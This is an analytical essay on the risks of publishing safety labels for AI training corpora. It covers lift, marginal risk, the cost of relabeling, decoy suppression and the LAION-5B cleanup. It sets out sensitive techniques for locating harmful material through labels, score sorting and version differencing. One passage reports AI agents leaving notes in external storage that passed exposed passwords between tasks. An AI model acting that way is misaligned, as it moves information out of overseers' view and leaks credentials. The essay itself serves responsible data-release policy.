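An audit of the classifier that Maini and colleagues released gives a better idea of what scores add. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used the classifier to score part of Dolma 3, a later version of Dolma. It gave 4.7% of documents a score of 3 or more and 1.0% the top score of 5. They then had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rescore two samples. Of 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5, Claude also gave 2.7% a 5 and rated 61% benign. Of 1,000 documents that the classifier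 had scored 3 or 4, Claude raised three to a 5.

If a publisher released only a flag for scores of 3 and above, about one flagged document in 120 would deserve a 5. If the publisher released the scores, a reader could start with the documents scored 5, of which one in 37 deserves that score. The scores make this search about three times shorter, but the estimate is rough because it depends on three documents in the second sample. Minder and colleagues did not check documents scored below 3, so the recall and the exact lift are unknown.

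They accepted this low precision because they used the scores to decide which documents should get a short written reflection on values, and a false alarm only meant adding one to a harmless document.

A reader can also combine two labels by keeping only the documents that both flag. Suppose each label has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent among harmful documents and among harmless ones. Both labels then flag 81% of the harmful documents and 0.01% of the harmless ones. The reader is left with about 10,800 documents, of which 810, or one in 13, are harmful. The combined lift is about 7,500, compared with 90 for each label alone.

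Errors in real labels are rarely independent. Two classifiers for dangerous chemistry will probably misclassify many of the same safety data sheets, and if they made exactly the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, added a list of hazardous names to a classifier for text about weapons of mass destruction, so that either could flag a document. The list brought no consistent improvement, possibly because the classifier already caught much of the text containing those names. A text classifier and a list of web domains might overlap less.

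How the publisher combines the labels also matters. Maini and colleagues took the higher of two scores, which raises recall. Someone who had both scores could instead take the lower one and get a shorter list with a larger share of harmful content. Publishing only the combined score would prevent this.

### What lift leaves out

Lift counts every harmful item equally. A label for rude posts could have a lift of 5,000 and do little damage, while one with a lift of 20 could lead someone to the address of a person in hiding. A releaser can partly correct for this by calculating lift for only the most severe items, which means dividing the label's recall for those items by the share of all items it flags. The result still doesn't measure how much harm one of those items would do.

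Lift also doesn't measure how many items a misuser needs, and for some purposes one is enough. If the 1,000 harmful documents each contain someone's national identity number, a fraudster who will take anyone's number can stop at the first, which takes about 12 minutes of reading to find with the better invented label. Raising the recall from 90% to 100% would hardly affect this person. The label is much less useful to someone who wants a particular person's number, because it doesn't show whose number is in which document.

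Training a model is different because it can take a large volume of text. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge missing from their filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology text, and the models still substantially resisted relearning it. Documents in their main corpus average about 1,200 tokens, so that is roughly 250,000 documents. If the invented corpus had documents of that length, the 900 harmful ones that the label catches would supply less than half a percent of that, however high the lift. For someone training a model, the total amount of harmful text and the label's recall matter more than the lift.

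The amount needed also depends on the method. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and one good document might be enough for that.

Finally, using lift assumes that readers can recognize a harmful item. Anyone can recognize an identity number, so each false alarm takes only a moment to dismiss. Instructions that would work are much harder to recognize. A layperson with 12 flagged documents, one of them workable, would have no safe way to tell which one it was. For such a reader, the label isn't much help unless its precision is close to 100% or an expert has also marked which instructions work.

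Even extremist text can be hard to judge. Mattheis, a specialist in extremism, closely read 30 of the documents that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed. Only 10 were extremist. Six were hate speech without extremist narratives, four were news reports, and others lacked the context needed to decide. The texts were long and partly in coded language, and Mattheis read them on three different days.

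A misuser who can't do this kind of reading could have a capable language model do it, and even a label with modest precision would then help. Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run over their whole corpus, so they scanned it with a much smaller model. Someone with the better of the invented labels would need to run the expensive model on about 10,900 documents instead of 100 million.

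## Judging whether the material could be found without the labels

Lift measures how much a label helps compared with reading documents at random, but people rarely search that way. They use a search engine or run their own classifier. The main objection to withholding labels is that the text is already public and anyone can label it with free software, so withholding them inconveniences honest researchers without stopping anyone else.

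The claim that the text is public is easy to check. It is false if the releaser's corpus is private, as most developers' training data is. If the corpus is public, the claim is true even for pages that are no longer on the live web, such as many of Lantern's health posts, because anyone can still download the copies in the corpus. It takes more work to find out how easily people can recreate the labels, and whether a small amount of remaining effort makes any difference.

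### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds, given what people could already do without it. The idea entered AI policy largely through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024), which applied it to models that anyone can download. Some researchers had warned that these models give out accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information is on the internet, so the warning doesn't show that the models make anyone less safe.

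*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* proposes six steps for assessing a misuse risk. An assessor names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk, then the existing defenses, looks for evidence that the release adds risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Six of the seven published studies checked against these steps were incomplete. The paper also applies the steps to two risks. Open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools. There was clear evidence of added harm from fake sexual images of real people, because the models let people with no editing skill make images of a chosen person.

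The steps work for labels too. For example, a fraudster who wants numbers to call could use the phone number spans in Lantern. The fraudster can already buy lists of numbers or write a short script to extract them from any web corpus, and phone companies already block some fraudulent calls. The spans would save perhaps an afternoon. People whose numbers are in the corpus could ask websites to take them down, but couldn't recall copies already made. The main assumption is that the fraudster can program, and the spans would save more time for someone who can't.

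The answer depends on the baseline the assessor compares the release with. Kapoor and colleagues note that this baseline can be a more restricted release instead of the status quo. An open file of toxicity scores may add almost nothing to a world that already has public toxicity classifiers. But if the alternative is giving the same file only to researchers who ask for it, the case for open publication depends on what the extra readers would do with it.

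A releaser should also express the added risk in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why by noting that the same percentage rise means far more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks. Labels that make rude posts a hundred times easier to find may do less harm than labels that make workable weapons instructions slightly easier to find.

If everyone takes whatever is already public as the baseline, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before measuring the increases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same objection to judging each open model against the last one, since developers can't take back an open model.

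Nobody can take back published labels, so each release can shift the baseline for judging the next. Suppose one group publishes toxicity scores for a corpus, another adds categories, a third divides the hate category by target group, and a fourth marks the exact passages. Each later group can truthfully say that the previous group's labels had already removed most of the work of finding the harmful material. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers have no shared baseline, and variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. A group releasing labels can avoid a shifting baseline by making two comparisons, one with everything now public and one with the unlabeled corpus.

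According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open models still don't systematically compare them with existing tools. The comparison is fairly easy for labels because the main alternative has a price.

### The price of making the labels again

These estimates assume that a high-end graphics processor rents for $3 an hour. Idahl and colleagues used roughly 13,800 processor-hours in their propella-1 run to annotate about 500 million documents for 18 properties each. That comes to about $41,000, or $83 per million documents. O'Brien and colleagues filtered over 400 million documents for weapons-related biology in about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. That is about 2,880 processor-hours, or roughly $20 per million documents. Their filtering was cheaper because the blocklist cleared about nine in ten documents without using a neural network.

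Better engineering could probably lower the second figure. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running their most compute-intensive filter took 0.83% as much arithmetic as training one of their models, which took about 15,600 processor-hours. At the training run's efficiency, the filter would have taken about 130 processor-hours, or $390.

Labeling the whole invented corpus of 100 million documents would cost between $2,000 and $8,300, at $20 to $83 per million documents. Finding one harmful document would cost only $2 to $9, because one document in 100,000 is harmful and a classifier with 90% recall has to process about 111,000 documents to catch one. The searcher also has to read through the false alarms, which takes 12 minutes per harmful document with the better of the two invented labels and 18 hours with the worse one.

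The objection is right about the price of computing, but the quality of the public classifiers matters far more. A releaser can measure how much publishing the labels would shorten the search by running the best public classifier on a sample of the corpus and dividing the lift of the unreleased labels by the lift of the public ones. If the releaser has the better invented label (lift 8,300), publishing it would shorten the search by a factor of about 92 when the public has the worse one (lift 90), but only 1.7 when the public classifier already has a lift of 5,000. This ratio can differ by category within one dataset. HarmFormer, for instance, is much better at finding toxic sexual content than hate and violence, so good hate labels would add more to it than good labels for sexual content.

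Withholding the labels also makes honest users repeat work that a single upload would have spared them. If 50 research groups each spent $8,300 to relabel the same corpus, they would spend $415,000 in total and end up with 50 slightly different sets of labels, which would make their results harder to compare.

### Searching the text directly

Some searches don't require a classifier, because several groups have built full-text indexes of training corpora that work like a web search engine. In 2024, Liu, Min and colleagues released infini-gram, which finds any exact phrase in trillions of words within milliseconds, and offered it through a public web page. The Allen Institute for AI built OLMoTrace (2025) on top of it. OLMoTrace highlights the passages in an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models that occur word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them.

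Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, indexed a larger collection, 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, a family of open Swiss models. Their index also handles misspellings and combinations of terms, which are difficult to search for with infini-gram's exact matching. They describe it as effectively an offline search engine for a curated part of the open web. They built it on a national supercomputer but published the code. They expected their storage to support a top speed of about 10,000 documents a second, at which the invented corpus would take under three hours to index.

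They built the index for safety work and tested it by searching for three lists of terms. The first was a dictionary of slurs and other abusive language, which the paper doesn't print because the dictionary's terms of service restrict it to approved research teams. The second was a public list of obscene words that Google had used to clean C4. The third was a list of 17 chemical terms, many of them ordinary industrial substances, which had no such restriction and which the paper does print. What became public depended on a license, whereas with an inventory of the kind described earlier, they would have considered what each list could help a reader do.

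Full-text search is better than labels for some purposes, such as finding a particular person, and much worse for others. Someone who searches for a name gets every page that mentions it, whereas a label for personal information would return pages about millions of strangers. Publishing the label therefore gives little extra help to a stalker who already knows a name, unless the stalker can combine the label with a name search to find the pages where the name appears near an address.

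A search engine finds only what the searcher can describe. Abuse is often written in coded language, and a layperson may not know the technical words in a dangerous document. Labels let that person find the material anyway. Labels like SafeC4's can also separate harmful pages from pages about harm, which a keyword search can't do.

AI agents reduce the skill this takes. The audit of FineWeb2's Slovak portion used an agent to look for faults in a web corpus, and an agent that can search for leftover email addresses to remove can also collect them. A person who can't program can ask a coding agent to download a classifier and run it. Commercial models may refuse if the purpose is plain, but the request often looks the same as one for an ordinary safety audit.

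### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, is a good test of what withholding achieves, because the team published almost everything except the flagged documents. The researchers, from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to know whether a model could be released safely for anyone to download. People can train a downloaded model further, and earlier work had shown that a few hundred steps of this usually undo safety training. A model that had never been trained on the dangerous material might be harder to make harmful.

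The study used the biology that someone would need to learn first, as defined by the public benchmark WMDP, as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge. A language model drew up the blocklist of 6,178 terms from papers that experts had marked as relevant. The classifier, which could return documents to the corpus if the blocklist had wrongly flagged them, was trained on about 198,000 documents.

They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. On the benchmark's harder multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model answered 43% correctly and the filtered models between 34% and 37%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones 24% to 27%, about the same as guessing. Filtering hardly changed the average score on four tests of general ability,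 which was 56.1% without it and between 55.5% and 57.9% with it.

The filtered models resisted relearning the removed subject through 10,000 steps of further training, over ten times more than models with the best existing safeguards withstood. O'Brien and colleagues also added deliberately false biology to the training data to try to confuse the model further, but this worked no better than filtering alone and sometimes worse.

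These results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, whose models became less safe when trained only on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the removed text teaches different things. A model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes from almost anywhere, and may need to see examples to learn to avoid them. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. If they are right, developers have a reason to keep toxic text and its labels, but can delete text that contains dangerous knowledge. Honest developers would then have the least need to share the most hazardous labels.

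The team withheld the removed documents "in an abundance of caution". The table shows what happened to the other parts.

| Part | Availability |
|---|---|
| Both training mixes, before filtering | Public |
| Filtered and unfiltered models | Public |
| Filtering and evaluation code | Public |
| Instructions given to the language model that built the blocklist | Printed in the paper |
| Blocklist | The paper prints a random sample of 100 terms; the project's Hugging Face collection doesn't list the full set |
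| Trained classifier | Not listed in the Hugging Face collection |
| Expert-marked papers | Available from the makers of WMDP on application |
| Removed documents | Withheld |

Someone who had the full blocklist could match words against it to recover everything it removed, without renting graphics processors. Someone without it would have to build a similar filter, and the paper describes the original closely enough that a skilled team could probably do so. Withholding the documents therefore means that a determined team would have to do some weeks of work and spend under $9,000 to run the filter, at the assumed rental price for graphics processors.

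The removed documents would also make a poor index of dangerous biology, because anyone looking for that material would have to filter them again. The blocklist removed about 34.5 million documents from the main training mix, with a lift of only about 12. Many false positives remained even after the classifier reviewed the flagged documents. The paper's random samples of what this two-stage filter removed include an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament canceled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices, and a question about how to make software harder to reverse engineer.

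O'Brien and colleagues do give a reason for caution elsewhere in the paper. They argue that anyone trying to restore the missing knowledge to a filtered model would find good training text harder to get than computing power. The removed documents are an obvious source of such text. If the team had published them with the classifier's scores, a reader could have sorted them by score and started at the top, skipping irrelevant documents about basketball and oil prices. Publishing both the filtered and unfiltered mixes would also have let readers identify the removed documents by comparing the two. Their collection includes only the unfiltered mixes.

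On balance, withholding the documents prevents little harm here and makes it harder for outsiders to check the filter for errors. The team explains that it could be fairly open because the stand-in knowledge isn't dangerous in itself. A team that filtered for real weapons knowledge would have a much stronger case for withholding the documents, but it would also have to withhold the blocklist and the classifier, because anyone who ran the filter could recover the documents.

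### Practical obscurity

The objection also assumes that having to spend a few dollars and an afternoon deters nobody. The US Supreme Court took the opposite view for criminal records in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for its summary of one man's arrests and convictions. Most of the entries were already public in courthouses and police stations around the country. The Court held that the FBI could refuse, because a person has a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of scattered records and a single computerized summary removes that obscurity.

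The Court also observed that if the summary had been freely available, the journalists would have had no reason to ask for it. The same reply applies to the objection about labels, since publishing labels that anyone could make in an afternoon would do little good for honest researchers either. The reply isn't decisive, because a small saving in time can be worthwhile when many honest users benefit, as with the 50 research groups. But a releaser who describes the labels as valuable to researchers and worthless to everyone else has to explain the difference.

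The ruling interprets a law about access to government records and places no duty on people who publish datasets. Its reasoning also depends on scattered records being slow to search, as they were in 1989. That reasoning applies best to labels on people. Someone who posted about their health on an old forum may have accepted that other members would read the post but counted on nobody else finding it.

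KC and colleagues explain more generally why this matters, using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In this theory, privacy depends much more on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it than on whether it is secret. On this view, saying "it was public anyway" doesn't answer a privacy complaint about a label. Their argument is normative, and they offer no data on how often labels or anything else cause such harm.

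Obscurity doesn't protect text that people already find easily, and it does little to stop someone determined. It does deter people who would look only if it took one click. Someone idly curious about a neighbor's health, for example, won't rent a graphics processor to find out. Most people who might misuse health labels are probably more like this person than like a professional data broker. Obscurity helps less with weapons knowledge, because the few people who would do serious harm with it are also unusually willing to make an effort.

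Agents may weaken the protection of obscurity faster than search engines did. Scattered information was protected in large part by the tedium of searching for it, which doesn't deter an agent. KC and colleagues report that in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents left notes in an external storage service, where agents working on other tasks found them. Exposed passwords passed from one task to another this way without anyone planning it.

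Expert labels are expensive to reproduce, even for a determined searcher. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for making WMDP's datasets and tests, which cover only stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. They expect a dataset of truly hazardous material to be harder to build because few people have the expertise, though they note that nobody knows how much effort an effective one would take. Cheap computing has made machine-made labels almost free, but it has done much less to lower the cost of a specialist's judgment on which instructions work. Publishing expert labels therefore gives a searcher for free what might otherwise have cost a few hundred thousand dollars and required the cooperation of people who would probably refuse.

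### What happened with earlier lists

Other fields have published, leaked or restricted lists of harmful things for decades. Their experience helps show which effects safety labels are likely to have, though none of it tests those labels directly.

In 2004 the British telecom company BT introduced Cleanfeed, a system that blocked web pages on a confidential list of child sexual abuse material. To save money, the system first ran a quick check to pick out traffic to suspicious addresses, then a slower one to compare the exact page with the list. Richard Clayton's *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System* (2005) showed that an outsider could tell from the system's responses which sites it treated as suspicious, and could easily compile a list of illegal sites this way. Outsiders could therefore learn much of the list even though BT had never published it.

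That finding applies directly to any public service that answers questions about hidden labels, such as a website that tells users whether a given page is flagged. It applies less well to a label file that nobody outside the team can query. Clayton also measured only whether the list could be recovered, and could not observe whether offenders recovered it.

In March 2009 WikiLeaks published 2,395 web addresses that it presented as the secret blocklist of Australia's communications regulator. The responsible minister at first denied that the list was genuine, noting that the official list had contained 1,061 addresses on the date in question, but later said that a newer leaked version seemed close to the official list. Press reports traced the leak to a maker of filtering software, which had needed a copy for its product to work. About half of the addresses had nothing to do with child abuse,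 including poker sites and the websites of a tour operator and a dentist.

The leak gave anyone who followed the news working addresses of illegal material. Nobody seems to have measured how many people used them, so the leak doesn't establish how much harm a published list does. The regulator had to share the list with the companies that would use it, which exposed it to leaks, and a releaser who gives labels to many partners takes the same risk. Secrecy also had a drawback, since the dentist might have stayed on the list much longer without the leak.

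Lumen, a research project that began at Harvard, has the opposite problem, because its purpose is publication. It collects notices from copyright holders and others asking companies like Google to remove material, so that researchers can see who is asking for what. By mid-2019 it held about twelve million notices that referred to close to four billion web addresses. Copyright holders complained that this amounted to a directory of pirated films and music. Lumen now shows the general public only the domain and the number of addresses in a notice. Anyone who gives an email address can see the full addresses in one notice a day, and researchers can apply for wider access.

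Lumen's limit deliberately uses practical obscurity. It barely affects a journalist who wants to check one notice, but it makes collecting a million addresses impractically slow. Lumen hasn't shown that the limit reduced piracy, and any reduction was probably small, since pirated films are easy to find in other ways. A limit like this would be more useful for material that is hard to find elsewhere, such as old health posts under real names.

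The best measurements come from computer security, where researchers have long argued whether to publish software flaws before most users have fixed them. Three studies looked at what attackers did.

| Study | Design | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) | Recorded attacks on computers set up to attract them, and compared secret, published and patched flaws | Attacks rose gradually after publication; a patch for a previously secret flaw brought a sudden spike |
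| Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) | Searched records from 11 million computers for flaws that attackers had used before publication | Found 18 such flaws; after publication, attacks on them grew by up to 100,000 times |
| Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) | Compared flaws published in full at once with flaws disclosed first to a limited group | Full publication led to earlier and more widespread attacks, but not to a larger total number |

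The study by Bilge and Dumitraş is the clearest evidence against the claim that publishing something changes nothing if some attackers can already find it. A few skilled attackers had used the 18 flaws for ten months on average before publication let everyone else use them too. The increase in attacks is an upper figure from a small group of flaws chosen because attackers had already found them useful, so it doesn't describe the typical flaw.

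Mitra and Ransbotham's result is closer to a releaser's choice between open and restricted publication, and it is less alarming. The total number of attacks stayed the same, and the attacks changed mainly in their timing and in how many targets they reached. Delay helps with software because users can install a fix in the meantime. Delaying the discovery of a phone number helps in the same way if its owner has the page taken down in that time. Nobody can issue a fix for working weapons instructions, so delaying their discovery only gains time.

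All three studies probably overstate the effect of labels that only point to harmful material. Most attackers couldn't have found the flaws themselves at any reasonable cost, so publication gave them new knowledge. But a reader could nearly reproduce a toxicity score with $20 of computing. The studies are a better guide to the effect of expert labels, which add knowledge much as a report of a flaw does.

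### Releasing a classifier or a term list instead

If the labels are cheap to reproduce, a releaser can publish the classifier that made them instead of the label file. A casual searcher looking for a file to open and sort then gets nothing usable, but honest users with the same corpus, classifier version and threshold can reproduce the labels almost exactly for $20 to $83 per million documents.

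Releasing a detector instead of the labeled spans is most attractive for personal data. A file of spans exposes particular people as soon as it is published, whereas a detector exposes nobody until someone runs it, and public detectors for phone numbers and email addresses already exist. Releasing a detector is least attractive for dangerous knowledge. A classifier trained on expert judgments reproduces part of the experts' skill, which is the most expensive part of the work, and anyone who has the classifier can apply that skill to text the experts never saw, including web pages published later.

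Releasing a classifier also undoes some other precautions. A releaser might publish yes-or-no flags but withhold the scores so that readers can't start with the worst documents. If the classifier is public, anyone can recover the scores by running it on only the flagged documents. If 1% of the corpus is flagged, this takes a hundredth of the computation needed to label the whole corpus.

A term list is easier to inspect than a classifier. A reader can see at once if a list meant to catch abuse contains words that a minority group uses about itself, and an author can see why a page was removed. A term list can also be used on any computer. These advantages make a list of common obscenities worth publishing, and the one that Google used for C4 has been public for years with no obvious harm.

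The same advantages count against publishing a specialist's list. Someone who doesn't know which terms to search for gets little from a full-text index like infini-gram or the one for Apertus, but with the list they can find matching documents in seconds, without running a classifier. Before publishing a list, a releaser should try it in a search tool for a public corpus and, if it is legal to open the results, check how many of the first hundred are harmful.

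## Removing flagged material without marking where it was

Some flagged material may be too harmful to publish even without its labels. Leaving it out, which statisticians call suppression, works well against a reader who sees only the new release. But it can make the missing items easier to find for a reader who also has an older copy.

A releaser can suppress records, spans or labels. Removing a whole record, such as the abusive forum post in the corpus of four invented documents, removes the harm and everything else in the document. Removing a span keeps the rest, so the club newsletter loses only the phone number. Span removal suits personal data, which is usually short and surrounded by harmless text, but rarely suits abuse or dangerous instructions, where deleting a few words does little to reduce the harm.

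Suppressing labels means withholding the scores or categories but leaving the text unchanged. This is most useful for labels that are hard to recreate, such as the chemist's notes in Lantern. But the releaser has to withhold the notes on every page, not just on the worst ones. If Lantern came with a note on every chemistry page except those with workable instructions, the missing notes would identify those pages as clearly as the notes did.

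### Comparing two versions of a corpus

In an invented example, a publisher releases version 1 of a ten-record corpus, then learns that record 7 abuses a private individual by name and record 3 contains a member's phone number. The table shows two ways to make version 2.

| Record | Version 1 | Version 2, plain | Version 2, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bread recipe | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | Football report | Kept | Kept |
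| 3 | Club newsletter | Kept, with a placeholder for the phone number | Kept, with a placeholder for the phone number |
| 4 | Quarrel about parking | Kept | Removed |
| 5 | Kettle review | Kept | Kept |
| 6 | Rant about a referee | Kept | Removed |
| 7 | Abusive post | Removed | Removed |
| 8 | Bus timetable | Kept | Kept |
| 9 | Scathing film review | Kept | Removed |
| 10 | Poem | Kept | Kept |

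Someone who has only the plain version 2 can't recover the post or the number, but someone who has both versions can recover them by differencing, which means comparing the two. Crossing off every record that appears in both leaves record 7, and comparing the two texts of record 3 gives the phone number. Differencing takes no classifier and produces no false alarms. Before the correction, a reader looking for abuse had to go through ten records, but now they need to open only one.

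With real datasets, the publisher's own tools often make the comparison. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory pointed out in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview by Hendrix (2023), that many datasets are stored in systems that record every change. If a maintainer deletes a few thousand links from such a dataset, the change log lists exactly those links.

Some projects deliberately publish a list of what they removed. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, an audit of FineWeb2's Slovak portion, released its corrections as a file of document identifiers to drop, so that users could fix their copies without downloading the corpus again. The file covers 1,615,885 documents, or 6.1% of the corpus. This is good practice for spam, which makes up most of the list, but people could use the same kind of file for illegal images to find them.

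Withdrawing version 1 helps only against people who haven't downloaded it yet. Removing the harmful records before the first release is much better, because then there is no earlier version to compare. Someone could still compare a web corpus with the raw Common Crawl pages, which remain public. But most corpora leave out so much of Common Crawl, for so many reasons, that a page's absence is weak evidence that it was removed as harmful.

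### Complementary suppression and decoys

Statistical offices met this problem in published tables, where readers can subtract one figure from another. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to protecting such tables, gives an example with the production of an economic sector in millions of euros. The sector as a whole produced 56,600. Two of its three subsectors produced 47,600 and 8,002, and the office suppresses the third figure because it would expose individual companies. Anyone can work it out:

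56,600 − 47,600 − 8,002 = 998

The office therefore suppresses one of the other two figures as well. The guide calls this secondary suppression, and Statistics Netherlands notes that it is also called "complementary" suppression.

The choice of the second figure to hide affects how closely readers can estimate the sensitive one. If the office hides the 8,002, readers can work out that the two hidden subsectors produced 9,000 between them, so the sensitive figure lies somewhere from 0 to 9,000. If it hides the 47,600 instead, the upper limit rises to 48,598, but readers lose the figure for most of the sector. The office has to make the sensitive figure uncertain enough without withholding too much other information.

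Labels can leak this way when a publisher releases totals along with some of the categories. Suppose a summary reports 500 flagged posts from one forum, each with a single category, and the public labels show 380 toxic posts and 117 with personal data. The publisher has withheld the category for dangerous knowledge, but readers can subtract to find that the forum has three such posts.

When a publisher removes whole records, decoys serve the same purpose as the second hidden figure. In the last column of the table, the publisher removes three heated but harmless records together with record 7. Comparing the versions now gives four candidates instead of one, and the lift falls from 10 to 2.5, but the corpus loses three harmless records.

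The number of documents the releaser must remove rises steeply with the level of protection. Lift is recall divided by flagged share. A removed set that includes every harmful item has a recall of 100%, so its lift is one divided by the share of the corpus removed. In the invented corpus of 100 million documents, removing only the 1,000 harmful ones gives a lift of 100,000. Removing 1,000 decoys as well halves the lift. Reducing it to 100 requires removing a million documents in total, and reducing it to 10 requires removing ten million, a tenth of the corpus.

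Nobody has a principled figure for how many decoys are enough. Statistical offices have the same difficulty choosing the minimum number of people or companies behind a published statistic. Ritchie (2022) writes that ten is a popular minimum because it is round and other people use it. An analysis by a UK statistics team in the early 2000s found that a higher minimum makes differencing harder, but the analysis is lost.

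Decoys also have to be removed in the same release as the flagged record and stay out of later ones. If the publisher has already released a version 2 that omits only record 7, removing records 4, 6 and 9 in version 3 does not hide that record, because readers can still compare the first two versions. Restoring the decoys later would be just as bad, since record 7 would again be the only one missing.

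Removing material in large batches helps hide each removal among the others, but it conflicts with the duty to act quickly. A person whose phone number is in a corpus shouldn't have to wait a year for the publisher to collect enough other removals. A publisher who can't do both can withdraw the whole dataset until the next batch is ready.

Decoys protect an item only if telling them apart from it takes some effort, so they don't protect the phone number in record 3. Even if the publisher also replaced the club's meeting times and postcode with placeholders, a reader who compared the versions would see all the deleted text and recognize the phone number immediately.

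### Stanford's search of LAION-5B

LAION is a nonprofit that builds open datasets for AI research. Its largest, LAION-5B, had more than 5.85 billion entries, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each published entry had a link to an image on the web, a caption and a few scores, including an estimate of how likely the image was to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable. LAION (2023) stressed that the dataset held no images.

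Thiel's study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), began with a tip that the dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material. The team sent a sample of suspicious links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognizes known abuse images, and got no matches. They then used the dataset's safety labels, among other things, to choose the entries most likely to be illegal, and began to get matches.

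The labels made the study practical. Thiel told Hendrix in the interview that PhotoDNA accepts about five links a second by default. At that speed, checking the whole dataset would take 37 years. LAION had added the scores to help users avoid explicit images, and Thiel said they were "definitely helpful to this research". Everyone else who had downloaded the dataset had the same scores.

The researchers never looked at the images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reported that the study identified 3,226 suspected entries and that outside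 organizations validated 1,008 of them. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so the dataset had probably once linked to more suspected material.

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published. It later complained that it had heard about the findings from a journalist only a day earlier, and Thiel told 404 Media that there had been no contact beforehand. The complaint is reasonable, because earlier notice would have let LAION stop distributing the links before anyone learned from the news that they existed.

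Copies of the dataset were still on other sites and on researchers' own disks. Thiel had started the project hoping to find and remove the illegal links, but came to think that removing only those links would give people with an old copy a "roadmap to the material itself". In the interview, Thiel instead proposed much broader removal, such as removing all explicit images or all images of children. Thiel also told 404 Media that websites should stop hosting the LAION datasets altogether.

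### Re-LAION-5B

LAION chose to clean the dataset and hide the illegal links among decoys. In August 2024, after more than eight months, it released Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the entries with lists from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds abuse images and gets them taken down. The lists contained 16.2 million hashes, which are short fingerprints of files or links. Thiel supplied another 3,114.

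| Supplier | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel, at Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 links this way, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they led to private information about children.

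LAION then also left out a far larger group of entries, which it selected using the old safety scores and keyword filters. One version of Re-LAION-5B omits 65 million entries, and a stricter one omits 176 million to remove most legal adult content as well. Users have to state their affiliation to download either version.

The announcement encourages people with old copies to compare them with the new version and delete whatever the new version lacks. It says the comparison is safe because the illegal links are mixed in with tens of millions of irrelevant ones, and the arithmetic supports part of that claim.

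| Set of entries | Size | Suspected links | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | One in 2.6 million | 1 |
| Removed entries, if LAION had removed only the 2,236 | 2,236 | All | 2.6 million |
| Removed entries, 65 million version | 65 million | One in 29,000 | 90 |
| Removed entries, 176 million version | 176 million | One in 79,000 | 33 |

The decoys made the removed set about 29,000 times less concentrated than it would have been with plain deletion. It still has about 90 times the concentration of suspected links in the original dataset, and the stricter version doesn't reduce that while the other version is available. Many of the 2,236 suspected links are dead, so at most one removed link in 29,000 leads to illegal material. But the calculation treats every removed entry as equally suspect, and other signals can help someone rule out some decoys.

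LAION's published totals are inconsistent, so these figures are approximate. The matches in its three lists add up to 2,861, not 2,236. Some links may have appeared on more than one list, but LAION doesn't say so in its announcement. LAION also reports 5.53 billion entries in the new dataset, but removing 65 million from 5.85 billion would leave about 5.79 billion. If the comparison turned up all of the roughly 320 million missing entries, the lift would be about 18.

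I think "safe" is too strong for a lift of 90. But the new release probably gave little help to someone who already had the old one. LAION picked the decoys largely by scores in the original dataset, and those scores already narrowed the search, as they had for Stanford. Most of the damage came from first releasing the links, and neither cleaning nor withdrawing the dataset could reverse it.

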